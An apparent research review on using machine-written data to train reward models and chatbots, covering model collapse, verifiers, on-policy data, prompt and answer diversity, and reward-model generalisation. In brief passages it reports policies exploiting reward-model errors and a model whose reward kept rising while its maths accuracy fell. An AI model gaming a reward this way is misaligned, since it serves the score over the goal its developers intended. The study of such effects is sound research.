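The researchers took 20,582 reasoning prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Mixtral, an open model, wrote both answers to each prompt. As in *Nemotron-Cascade*, the rejected answer was a good reply to an altered prompt. In each round, the current judge gave 15 reasoned verdicts on every pair. The researchers kept one verdict that agreed with the built-in label, discarded the pair if none did, and fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct afresh on the verdicts they had kept.

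The judge's score on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better of two answers, rose from 75.4 to 88.3 after five rounds. The same recipe with human labels from the HelpSteer2 dataset reached 85.6 after one round and peaked at 87.0. A conventional reward model that Nvidia trained on those human labels scored 88.8, so the lower peak doesn't show that the labels were worse.

Tests against human verdicts gave mixed results. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the judge's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, its agreement with people rose from 77.8% to 79.0% in the first round and was 78.9% after the fifth.

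People wrote the prompts in this experiment, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a starting model already reasonably well aligned with human preferences. Their starting model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had already been trained with a good deal of human feedback. The pairs were also not strictly on-policy, since Mixtral wrote them. The result supports the claim that a good judge can be trained on model-written pairs, but not the claim that the pairs should come from the policy.

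A successor, *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text, using only the model's own output to make the training pairs. For questions with a definite answer, it takes a majority vote among the model's attempts. For open-ended ones, it inserts deliberate errors into an answer to create the rejected version. Majority voting works if the model's mistakes vary between attempts, but if the model makes the same mistake most of the time, the vote will mark it as correct. Each round also fine-tunes the previous round's judge instead of starting afresh, so a mistake could persist in the weights as well as in the data.

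### What collapse depends on

In the current edition of his book, Lambert argues that model-written data doesn't inevitably lead to collapse. He associates collapse mostly with models that train on their own unfiltered, repetitive output, with no other model involved. He thinks developers can largely avoid it by mixing in human data, using a variety of teacher models, removing duplicates and filtering strictly. He concludes that the leading developers can and should use synthetic data at scale.

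The experiments by Shumailov and colleagues and by Hodel and West mostly support Lambert's advice, since keeping some original data or using several models limited the damage. But a developer can't fully follow both his advice and the on-policy argument, because on-policy answers all come from one model, while answers from a variety of teachers are nearly all off-policy. *West-of-N* compromises by using a single model's answers but keeping only two out of every 64 and adding an equal number of human pairs.

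### Are a policy's own answers always the best?

Several comparisons from 2025 and 2026 find that on-policy data are often, but not always, better than off-policy data. These comparisons use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either on its own answers or on answers that other models had written for *UltraFeedback*. The same reward model ranked both sets. Compared with training on the other models' answers, training on its own gave a win rate 5.7 points higher on maths and 7.0 higher on coding, but 2.9 lower on creative writing and 3.3 lower on personal recommendations. An even mix did best overall, scoring 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 27.3% for the model's own answers and 27.9% for the other models' answers.

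Variety is one likely reason the mix worked better. Li and Khashabi tried to get variety from the model itself, by sampling more randomly or by asking for a different answer each time. Neither method worked as well as the mix, because the more varied answers were also worse.

The best source of answers also depends on the model being trained. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points from its own answers and 3.1 from other models' answers. Zephyr-7B, which had had less training, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from other models'. Phi-2, a smaller model, got slightly worse when trained on its own answers.

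After one round of training on other models' answers, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own answers and only 3.0 from more of the other models' answers. Sun and colleagues infer that a model first needs diverse answers to learn the preferences and later needs high-quality answers to refine them.

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between answer quality and distribution shift. A lightly trained Mistral model learned more from the answers of Qwen2.5-72B, a far stronger model, than from its own, while Llama-3 and Gemma-2 models with full instruction training did better with their own. The researchers then had the stronger model write the first few tokens of an answer and the model being trained finish it, which worked better than using either model's answers alone.

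The strongest recent support for on-policy data comes from Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*. They trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs chosen from 64 of its own answers per prompt, and its benchmark scores improved in 10 of 14 settings. With answers from aya-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were smaller and often vanished. They conclude that the source of the answers matters, rather than their quality. That is hard to establish because they tested only one outside generator, and it was a much weaker model. The difference was also small. With joint training on seven languages, the average gain was about 0.4 points with the model's own answers and 0.2 with aya-3B's.

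It is unclear how much of this applies to reward models. In all four studies, an existing reward or preference model ranked the answers, so the experiments compare how well different answers work as training data for a policy. A stronger model's answers can help a policy because they contain things it could not have written itself. A reward model needs them less because it doesn't have to write anything. The benefit of variety seems more likely to apply to reward models, since answers from several models can supply contrasts that one model's answers lack.

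Zhang and colleagues also tried the most on-policy arrangement, in which the policy keeps writing new answers during training and a fixed reward model scores them. On Danish tasks this barely changed the policy's performance, while training on a fixed set of its earlier answers improved performance by about 0.6 points. The researchers suspect that the continuous loop amplified the reward model's biases, but they tested only one language and call the result suggestive. If they are right, fresh answers from the policy are of limited use unless the developer also retrains the reward model on them, as Pace and colleagues did in each round.

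## The view that the outcome depends on what enters from outside

On a third view, who wrote the text matters less than whether each round brings in information that the models lack. That information can come from human labels, running code, a proof checker or a collection of documents. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) sorts earlier results this way: training tends to fail when a model mostly recycles its own output, and to succeed when a strict check or a stable outside reference guides it.

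This view would explain why Shumailov and colleagues' models deteriorated most without real data, while Pace and colleagues' reward models, which always trained partly on human pairs, improved.

### Adding to the original data or replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out how much developers gain by keeping their old data. They used linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. The first model estimates the weights from $T$ real examples, whose outputs contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. It then generates new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. If each new batch replaces the last, the expected error of the $n$th model is

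$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

If developers add each batch to everything that came before, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

The sum in brackets never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. The $n$th batch makes up only $1/n$ of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the weights $1/n$ as far and adds $1/n^2$ as much squared error.

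Part of the benefit comes simply from having more data. To separate this out, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a dataset that grows at the same rate but comes entirely from the latest model. With 10 inputs, 111 examples per batch and a noise variance of 1, the errors are:

| Models trained so far | Replace old data | Growing dataset, all from the latest model | Add to old data |
|---|---|---|---|
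| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.164 |

More synthetic data slows the growth a great deal, but the growth stops only when the old data is kept. Even then, every later model is worse than the first, because no outside information enters after the original batch.

Language models of 9 to 125 million parameters behaved much as the formulas predict. Their error on unseen text rose when generated stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to the old ones. The original data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So model-written data was enough to prevent collapse, as long as it came from outside the loop and stayed in the training set.

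The results were less reassuring for a generator of face images. With accumulated data, its error still rose slowly, and it seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. A bound on average error doesn't rule out such losses, which are the ones that worry the pessimists. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* reports a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data, the model got better at some kinds of maths problem it was already good at, such as those about money, and worse at kinds it was weaker at, such as algebra.

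### Selecting is easier than writing

Old data can stop a decline but can't supply anything new. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* that a verifier can. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects samples, such as a person, a program or another model. Like a reward model, it only has to judge samples, which is easier than generating them.

Researchers trained a small network to compute the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices, a task in which a program can check every answer. When the network gave one answer per matrix, it was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of the matrices. When it generated 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of them. But picking the candidate that the network rated most probable gave an accuracy of only 19.2%, so the network's own confidence did not reliably identify the accurate candidates.

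How good does the verifier have to be? Feng and colleagues answer this for a simple classifier with two classes. Suppose the generator gives a share $p$ of examples the wrong label. The verifier keeps a correctly labelled example with probability $\phi$ and a wrongly labelled one with probability $\psi$. With unlimited data, a classifier trained on the examples that remain becomes perfect if

$$p<\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

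Above that threshold it learns the exact opposite of the truth. The condition is equivalent to $(1-p)\phi>p\psi$, meaning correct labels must outnumber wrong ones after selection.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the verifier keeps 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. That leaves 360 correct labels and 180 wrong ones, so training succeeds. Training would fail if more than 75% of the original labels were wrong. With 800 wrong labels, for example, 180 correct and 240 wrong ones would remain.

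In the eigenvalue task, a new network trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the network that generated them. Filtering the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. The new network outperformed the generator once the threshold in the formula reached about 0.65, equivalent to a verifier that keeps every right answer and about 54% of the wrong ones.

The workshop version of *Beyond Model Collapse* presents this kind of result as validating methods such as RLHF. The result does support them, but the theorem assumes that wrong labels are random, and a labeller's mistakes often follow a pattern. A labeller could be right about 95% of all pairs and still mislabel every pair about crushing tablets by rejecting the safer answer.

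Feng and colleagues also had Llama-2 write news summaries and then trained it on a selection of them. Training on the summaries that Llama-2 itself rated most probable made it better than the original generator. Llama-3 was the better summariser, but training on its selections helped about as much as training on random ones. Feng and colleagues attribute Llama-2's improvement from its own selections to the articles, most of which the generator had not trained on, so the inputs supplied outside information. By analogy, new human prompts might add information to a preference dataset even if models write and label all the answers.

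### Where repeated selection ends up

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study many rounds of selection with an imperfect verifier. They again use linear regression. The verifier has an estimate of the true weights, with a margin of error wide enough to include them. It only accepts or rejects each example, depending on how close the output is to what the estimate predicts. The first model is trained on real data. In each round after that, the current model generates examples, the verifier filters them, and a new model is trained only on those it accepts.

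The mechanism is easiest to see in a made-up case where the model is a single number and the true value is 0. The verifier accepts any number between −1.7 and 2.3, a range centred on 0.3. The model generates numbers from a bell curve centred on its current estimate, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the accepted numbers becomes the next estimate.

Suppose a small real sample gives a first estimate of −0.5. The verifier rejects the 11.5% of generated numbers that fall below −1.7, but only 0.3% are too high. Since nearly all the rejected numbers are low ones, the average of the rest rises to −0.29. With unlimited samples, the estimates continue like this:

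| Round | Starting from −0.5 | Starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −0.29 | 0.15 |
| 2 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The poor first estimate improves for several rounds, passes the true value and then gets worse, while the good one gets worse from the start. Both stop at 0.3 because the verifier rejects equal numbers on each side at that point.

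Yi and colleagues prove that this always happens when the verifier's range has two ends. If $x_k$ is the estimate after $k$ rounds, $c$ is the verifier's centre and $n_j$ is the number of accepted samples in round $j$, then, for a standard deviation of 1,

$$\mathbb{E}(x_k-c)^2\le\rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}(x_0-c)^2+\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\rho^{2(k-j)-1}}{n_j}$$

where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. The first term is the starting distance from the verifier's centre, which fades with every round. The second is sampling noise, which disappears if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. The true value appears in neither term. In the made-up case $\rho$ is 0.77. A stricter verifier that accepted only numbers from −0.7 to 1.3 would lower it to 0.29, and the estimate would reach 0.3 sooner. The theorem for linear regression is the same, with each weight moving to the verifier's value for it.

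Selection can still help at first, because a small real sample is noisy and the verifier pulls extreme estimates back. If the made-up case starts from $n_0$ real numbers, their average has an expected squared error of $1/n_0$. After one round with unlimited generated numbers, the expected squared error is about

$$0.0048+\frac{0.58}{n_0}$$

The verifier has cut the noise by about 40% and added a small bias, which reduces the overall error only if there were fewer than about 87 real numbers. After many rounds the squared error settles at 0.3², or 0.09, which is lower than the error from the real data alone only if there were 11 numbers or fewer. If the verifier were centred exactly on the truth, repeated selection would bring the estimate to the truth.

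Yi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with images. They trained a generator on only 500 handwritten digits and a verifier on as many as 60,000. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10% of generated images that the verifier rated most realistic. The best FID, a standard measure of image quality on which lower is better, was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 images. With verifiers trained on fewer images, quality plateaued early or declined. When the generator started with all 60,000 images, selection prevented collapse but didn't improve quality, presumably because the verifier provided little new information.

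In a longer run they also measured how well the generator accounted for real images it hadn't seen. This improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, although the generated digits kept getting sharper. The verifier selected for realism, and a developer who measured only realism would have missed the decline.

### When the verifier is a reward model from the same loop

In chatbot training, the policy corresponds to the estimate and the reward model to the verifier. If language models wrote and labelled the reward model's training pairs, their shared mistakes shift its centre. Repeated selection then moves the policy towards those mistakes, even if the first policy did not make them. Under Wu and colleagues' condition, a fixed labeller's mistakes don't grow, but under the verifier theorem, the policy in the simple model ends up adopting them completely.

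*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) presents a method for improving a language model without any training data, but acknowledges that where no checkable reward exists, performance is limited by "the judgement quality of the utilized reward model".

A reward model could also do worse than a verifier centred on 0.3. Yi and colleagues prove that if the verifier rejects only numbers that are too low, or only those that are too high, the estimate drifts without limit. A reward model that scores longer answers higher, however long they get, resembles such a verifier. In practice, the usual penalty on straying from an earlier version of the policy should hold back the drift.

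Developers can shift the reward model's centre by retraining it as they go, but something has to move the centre towards the truth. If the developer in the made-up case recentred the verifier on the model's latest numbers after round 20, the new centre would again be 0.3.

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) tested this difference on models that write programs. In each round, a model wrote a pool of code, a review step selected 5,000 samples, and the model trained on them. Some reviews applied fixed criteria independent of the model, while in others the model judged its own code. Useful reviews only slowed the collapse, compared with training on unfiltered code, so a fixed outside check isn't automatically enough. The paper also proves that if a model accepts enough of its own output, self-review becomes equivalent to no review.

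*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It uses a "gold-standard" reward model to simulate people's true preferences, and repeatedly trains a reward model and then a policy. Over the rounds, the trained reward models came closer to the gold standard and the policies exploited the reward models' errors less, though the gains began to level off after three rounds. A gold standard is much better outside information than most developers have, so the result shows what repeated retraining can do under good conditions.

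### From simple statistical models to language models

These theorems describe models far simpler than a chatbot. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a single true set of weights, while for language a single true model may not exist. People disagree about what makes a good answer, so there may be no equivalent of the 0 in the made-up case. Another difference is that their verifier accepts or rejects samples, whereas a reward model's scores are usually used to train the policy through reinforcement learning.

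Even within linear regression, some results depend on the setup. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, point out that Yi and colleagues use inputs in fixed, separate directions, which splits the problem into many problems of estimating a single number. Sheen and Zhou draw the inputs at random and assume a verifier that measures every error exactly. Even with this verifier, stricter selection doesn't always lower the final error, because it leaves fewer examples. If training updates only some of the weights, errors in the frozen ones also influence which examples pass, and the final error can fall and then rise as selection gets stricter. When training repeatedly updates all the weights, though, sufficiently strict selection makes the first model's error shrink quickly, as in the earlier theorem.

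Yi and colleagues also tested a language model, SmolLM2-135M, on news summaries. Over 15 rounds, selection raised its scores until they levelled off, while without selection they stayed near the starting point. But the verifier compared each summary with one written by a person, so human information entered in every round. The experiment supports the claim of an early gain but provides little evidence about where a biased verifier would lead.

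The closest parallel in larger language models comes from He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter model for giving whichever answer to a maths problem was most common among its own attempts. They prove that, if the most common answer stays the same, the model comes to give it every time, whether or not it is right. In the experiment, the model was at first as accurate as one trained with the correct answers, but its accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. The most stable settings they found delayed the fall to about 1,000 training steps but did not prevent it.

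When they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with a related reward based on its own confidence, its main answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, the model just became more confident. This closely resembles an estimate settling on its verifier's centre, except that here the centre is the model's own initial answer. Training on problems the model mostly got wrong still taught it to solve two others it had also been getting wrong, which the simple theory doesn't predict.

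He and colleagues expect more from outside checks, since a compiler doesn't become less reliable as the model improves. Documents may help too. In *SPICE* (2025), a model wrote its own questions from a large collection of texts, and it improved only a little without them. Neither kind of check covers everything a reward model has to score. A compiler can reject a broken program and a document can settle a question of fact, but neither can show whether a reply to a grieving person is kind or intrusive.

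## Are machine-written prompts and answers narrower than human ones?

The pessimists assume that models write a narrower range of prompts and answers than people do. Researchers have tested this by comparing the texts directly, without training a reward model. By the usual measure, the best machine-written prompt sets are about as varied as real users' prompts, but a set can score high without matching what people ask. Models' answers are more alike than people's, though the best-known figures overstate the difference.

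### How varied are the prompts?

To compare thousands of prompts, researchers turn each one into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from the text. Texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, drew $N=10{,}000$ prompts at random from each of seven datasets and computed the average distance between the embeddings $e_i$:

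$$\text{diversity}=1-\frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

| Dataset | Where the prompts come from | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | People talking to chatbots | 0.93 |
| WebR-Pro | GPT-4o-mini, working from web pages | 0.93 |
| Magpie | Llama-3-70B-Instruct, given no examples | 0.92 |
| WebR-Basic | Llama-3-70B-Instruct, working from web pages | 0.91 |
| Evol Instruct | A model elaborating on seed prompts | 0.88 |
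| OpenHermes | A mix of open datasets | 0.87 |
| WebInstruct | Questions and answers extracted from web pages | 0.84 |

WebR is the researchers' own method, and its better version matches the real users. The older Evol Instruct and OpenHermes sets fall short.

However, much of WebR's variety comes from web pages written by people. For two thirds of the prompts, a model writes a request to rewrite or summarise a web page, and the page is included in the prompt. For the other third, the model guesses a question that the page would answer. The embeddings of most WebR prompts therefore partly reflect text from the web. Magpie's 0.92 is better evidence of what a model can do alone, although its prompts may reflect the private data that Meta trained the model on.

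An average over pairs can also change little when a set covers many more topics. If a set of 10,000 prompts covers 20 unrelated topics, with 500 identical prompts on each, its diversity is 0.95. With 1,000 topics and ten identical prompts on each, it is 0.999, so fifty times as many topics raise the score by only about 0.05.

The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, separates these two sets clearly. It starts from a table of the similarities between all $n$ prompts, divides every entry by $n$, and computes the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$. These add up to 1 and can be read as the shares of the set that lie in separate directions of meaning. The score is

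$$\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes the result as an effective number of unique elements. It is 1 if all the prompts are identical and $n$ if no two have anything in common. For the two made-up sets it is 20 and 1,000.

*From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its million machine-written prompts had a higher Vendi score, a measure of diversity, than the other synthetic sets it tested. It doesn't compare them with real users' prompts, so the result can't show whether machine-written prompts are narrower than human ones.

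Neither average distance nor the Vendi score is much use for detecting missing rare requests. Suppose ten of 10,000 prompts are about crushing tablets and resemble nothing else in the set. Deleting them lowers an average distance of 0.93 by about 0.0001 and a Vendi score of 1,001 by about 1.

### Do the prompts match what people ask?

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared real and synthetic questions for a chatbot at one faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. The chatbot looks up answers in the faculty's web pages and documents. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from those sources. The researchers also surveyed students about what they had recently needed to know, and 89 students supplied 322 distinct questions.

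The real questions averaged 6.8 words and the synthetic ones 15.7. A synthetic question might ask what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote things like "Timetable?". The topics differed too:

| Topic | Share of real questions | Share of synthetic questions | Real share ÷ synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class schedules | 27.0% | 8.3% | 3.3 |
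| Academic calendar | 7.5% | 0% | – |
| Internships | 2.2% | 9.7% | 0.23 |
| Thesis procedures | 1.2% | 6.3% | 0.19 |

The last column gives the same kind of weight as the calculation about tables, but for prompts instead of answers. If a reward model were trained and tested on the synthetic questions, its mistakes about class schedules would matter 3.3 times as much in use as in the test, and its mistakes about the academic calendar would not appear in the test at all.

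Yet the synthetic questions draw on 165 sources, while the real questions that a fixed source could answer draw on only 53. The synthetic questions are also spread more evenly over the topics, so by average distance they might well count as more diverse. They miss what students ask because students keep asking about the same few things. A quarter of the answerable real questions led to a single source, the academic calendar.

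Writing more synthetic questions wouldn't close the gap in topics between them and the real ones. Kucia and Gawlik measured this gap at 0.203 bits, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). To check whether the unequal numbers of questions explained it, they repeatedly drew 165 synthetic questions at random, matching the number of answerable real ones. These samples typically differed from the full synthetic set by only 0.016 bits. Each sample covered about 93% of the full set's topics, so the remaining questions reached more documents but hardly any new topics.

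Nearly half of the real questions could not be answered from a fixed source. Some needed live data or personal details, and others were too vague. A good reply to such a question might ask for more information or say that the chatbot can't answer. If a generator writes every question from a document, the reward model has little chance to learn that such replies are good.

So a set of prompts can be widely spread and still miss what people ask. It is less clear how often this happens, because these questions come from one university system and one generator at its default settings. Students may also write more tersely in a survey than in a chat, as Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge.

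*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) found a similar result that survey fatigue can't explain, because its 1,000 real queries came from the logs of a Danish search system. They averaged 7.0 words, while queries written by GPT-5.2 averaged 21.5. A set of keyword queries from GPT-3.5 Turbo came close to the real average, at 6.5 words, but only 11% of them had three words or fewer, compared with 27% of the real ones. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) also found that real queries were shorter, in a small set of 51 real and 31 synthetic web searches.

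All three comparisons involve people looking something up. Someone who wants help with a difficult letter will probably write more, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to chatbots in general.

Quality filters may widen the gap. Zhu, Xu and colleagues had a model score prompts on seven criteria, including specificity, and discarded synthetic prompts that met fewer than three, since these tend to be unclear or ambiguous. They also applied the criteria to about 690,000 real prompts and drew the examples that guided the generator from the 29,000 (4%) that met all seven. In one generated prompt, a medical researcher asks a 51-word question about detecting mutations in thyroid cells. A prompt like "Timetable?" would probably fail such a filter, although the policy will have to answer prompts like it.

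### How alike are the answers?

A reward model learns from the differences between two answers to the same prompt, so it matters how much those answers differ. The best-known measurements are in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The paper took 100 open-ended requests based on WildChat, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. It reports 25 of the models in detail. The sampling settings allowed plenty of randomness.

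For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers was above 0.8. Different models' answers were almost as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same one, word for word. The metaphors about time appeared to fall into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

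Two answers to the same request always have something in common, so these figures mean little without a comparison. Jiang, Chai and colleagues report a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers paired at random across all requests. They describe this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer comparison. They obtained the original answers of 43 of the models and measured how similar two answers to the same request are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas by grouping the answers' embeddings and, separately, by having Claude Fable 5 read the answers.

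| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | About 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped embeddings) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by Claude) | 0.70 | 20% |

A similarity of 0.7 therefore doesn't show that two models had the same idea. But this comparison doesn't explain all of the high similarity. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that, in a test of a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas.

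Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the claim that the metaphors fall into two groups. Of the original models' answers, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving, while others used many rarer images. Two answers drawn at random would both use the river about 81% of the time. This is a problem for preference data if developers draw pairs at random, but less of one if they generate many answers and select contrasting ones, as Han and colleagues recommend, because the models do produce rarer ideas.

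### How alike are people's answers?

Human answers might be just as lopsided, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. *Artificial Hivemind* has no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowdworkers, but suspected that language models had written most of them and didn't use them as a baseline.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took the human answers for *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* from OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers. They chose 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with about three answers from different people, and collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models.

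| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Schaeffer and colleagues used the same embedding model and measured a similarity of 0.11 between unrelated answers. After subtracting that baseline, two people's answers are about 85% as similar as two models' answers (0.547 versus 0.640). The figure is rough because the prompts differ, but it suggests that most of the similarity reported in *Artificial Hivemind* comes from answering the same request.

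The remaining gap of 0.093 between pairs of models and pairs of people looks real. It appeared in every language but Basque, and 245 of the 253 pairs of models were more alike than people were. Each of the other eight pairs included one of two very small models whose output in languages other than English was often incoherent.

The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which may have affected the comparison. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between a single model and people barely changed, but they didn't repeat this check for pairs of different models. Wenger and Kenett (2025) provide some of the missing evidence in *We're Different, We're the Same*. On a creativity test that involves naming unusual uses for everyday objects, they found that different models' answers were more alike than people's, even when they compared only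 one-word answers.

### What do more generators add?

The common remedy for narrow data is to generate it with many models, as Cui and colleagues did with their pool of 17. Davey and colleagues' figures partly support this approach. Two answers from the same model have an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models. This drop closes just over half the gap to the human figure.

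But other models add variety mostly in form. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures. On each measure's scale, 1 means two models' answers are as alike as two answers from one model, and 0 means they are no more alike than random pairs from the whole collection.

| Measure | Similarity between models |
|---|---|
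| Embeddings of whole answers | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence match in content | 0.805 |
| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.242 |
| Opening phrases | 0.115 |
| Closing phrases | 0.101 |

The models' answers have similar content in different words. A larger pool of generators should therefore help separate style from quality, as Cui and colleagues intended. It does much less to restore missing content. If all 17 models in a pool leave out the warning about slow-release tablets, the pooled answers will lack it too, however much their styles vary.

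Despite these results, models may not be converging steadily. Qiu and colleagues also compared five families of open-weight models released from 2024 to 2026. The distance between different models' answers shrank by 10.0% when measured with embeddings of whole answers, but grew by 9.6% when measured sentence by sentence. The second result deserves more weight because, in their tests, the sentence measure correlated better with people's judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing (0.61, against 0.42). Over the same period, answers from the same model became more alike on most measures. If that continues, relying on a single generator will become riskier, and adding a second will help more.

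*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that answers in preference data, even when they came from several models, varied too little for standard training methods to learn how people's preferences differ along two major dimensions of global values. Prompting for deliberately varied answers significantly improved learning of the preferences that existing data serve badly.

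Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether five rewordings of a request for metaphors made the answers more varied, across 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective rewording, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective rank of the pooled answers (a measure closely related to the Vendi score) from 44 to 120. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Prompting clearly made the wording more varied and the most common idea less dominant, but it may not have produced more ideas.

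They didn't test whether the answers stayed as good. Li and Khashabi's results give some reason to doubt it, since asking their model for a different answer each time made its answers worse. Lower quality matters less when training a reward model than when training a policy directly, because every preference pair needs a worse answer anyway. But the unusual answers still have to resemble what the policy might write, and the labeller has to recognise the good ones.

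## Do reward models fail on prompts and answers unlike their training data?

Narrow training data matters because, in most tests, reward models judge unfamiliar prompts and answers less accurately than familiar ones. Accuracy typically falls by 5 to 15 percentage points when the answers change. There are exceptions, including a reward model trained on machine-labelled pairs that lost no accuracy when tested on human votes. The evidence that circularity causes the failures is weaker, because few of these experiments compare model-written data with anything else.

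### Translated prompts and answers

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested an open reward model on pairs of summaries like those it had trained on. They then tested it with the prompts, the answers or both machine-translated into French, Spanish or German.

| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
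|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Translated answers lowered the reward model's accuracy more than translated prompts did, and also made the model overconfident. In a separate test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Accuracy fell less than they expected, even when the prompts had become pure noise.

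This suggests that the scores depended only weakly on the prompt, so changing it could do little harm. That would be a flaw in a chatbot's reward model, because whether a warning about slow-release tablets is vital or padding depends on the question.

Translation is also a weak stand-in for a new generator. It changes nearly every word but keeps most of the content, and it changes both answers in a pair the same way. Answers from a new generator are in the same language but include different facts, leave out different things and contain different mistakes. A reward model could handle one kind of change well and the other badly. The translation software may also have blurred the differences that people had judged, in which case some of the reward model's apparent errors are errors in the labels. The researchers say that the random word changes don't represent any real-world shift.

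### Moving to another dataset

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, used more realistic changes. They compared ordinary reward models, which have a separate scoring layer, with the implicit reward models that come with direct preference optimisation. A policy $\pi$ trained by that method can also score an answer, by how much more likely the training has made it:

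$$r=\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})}$$

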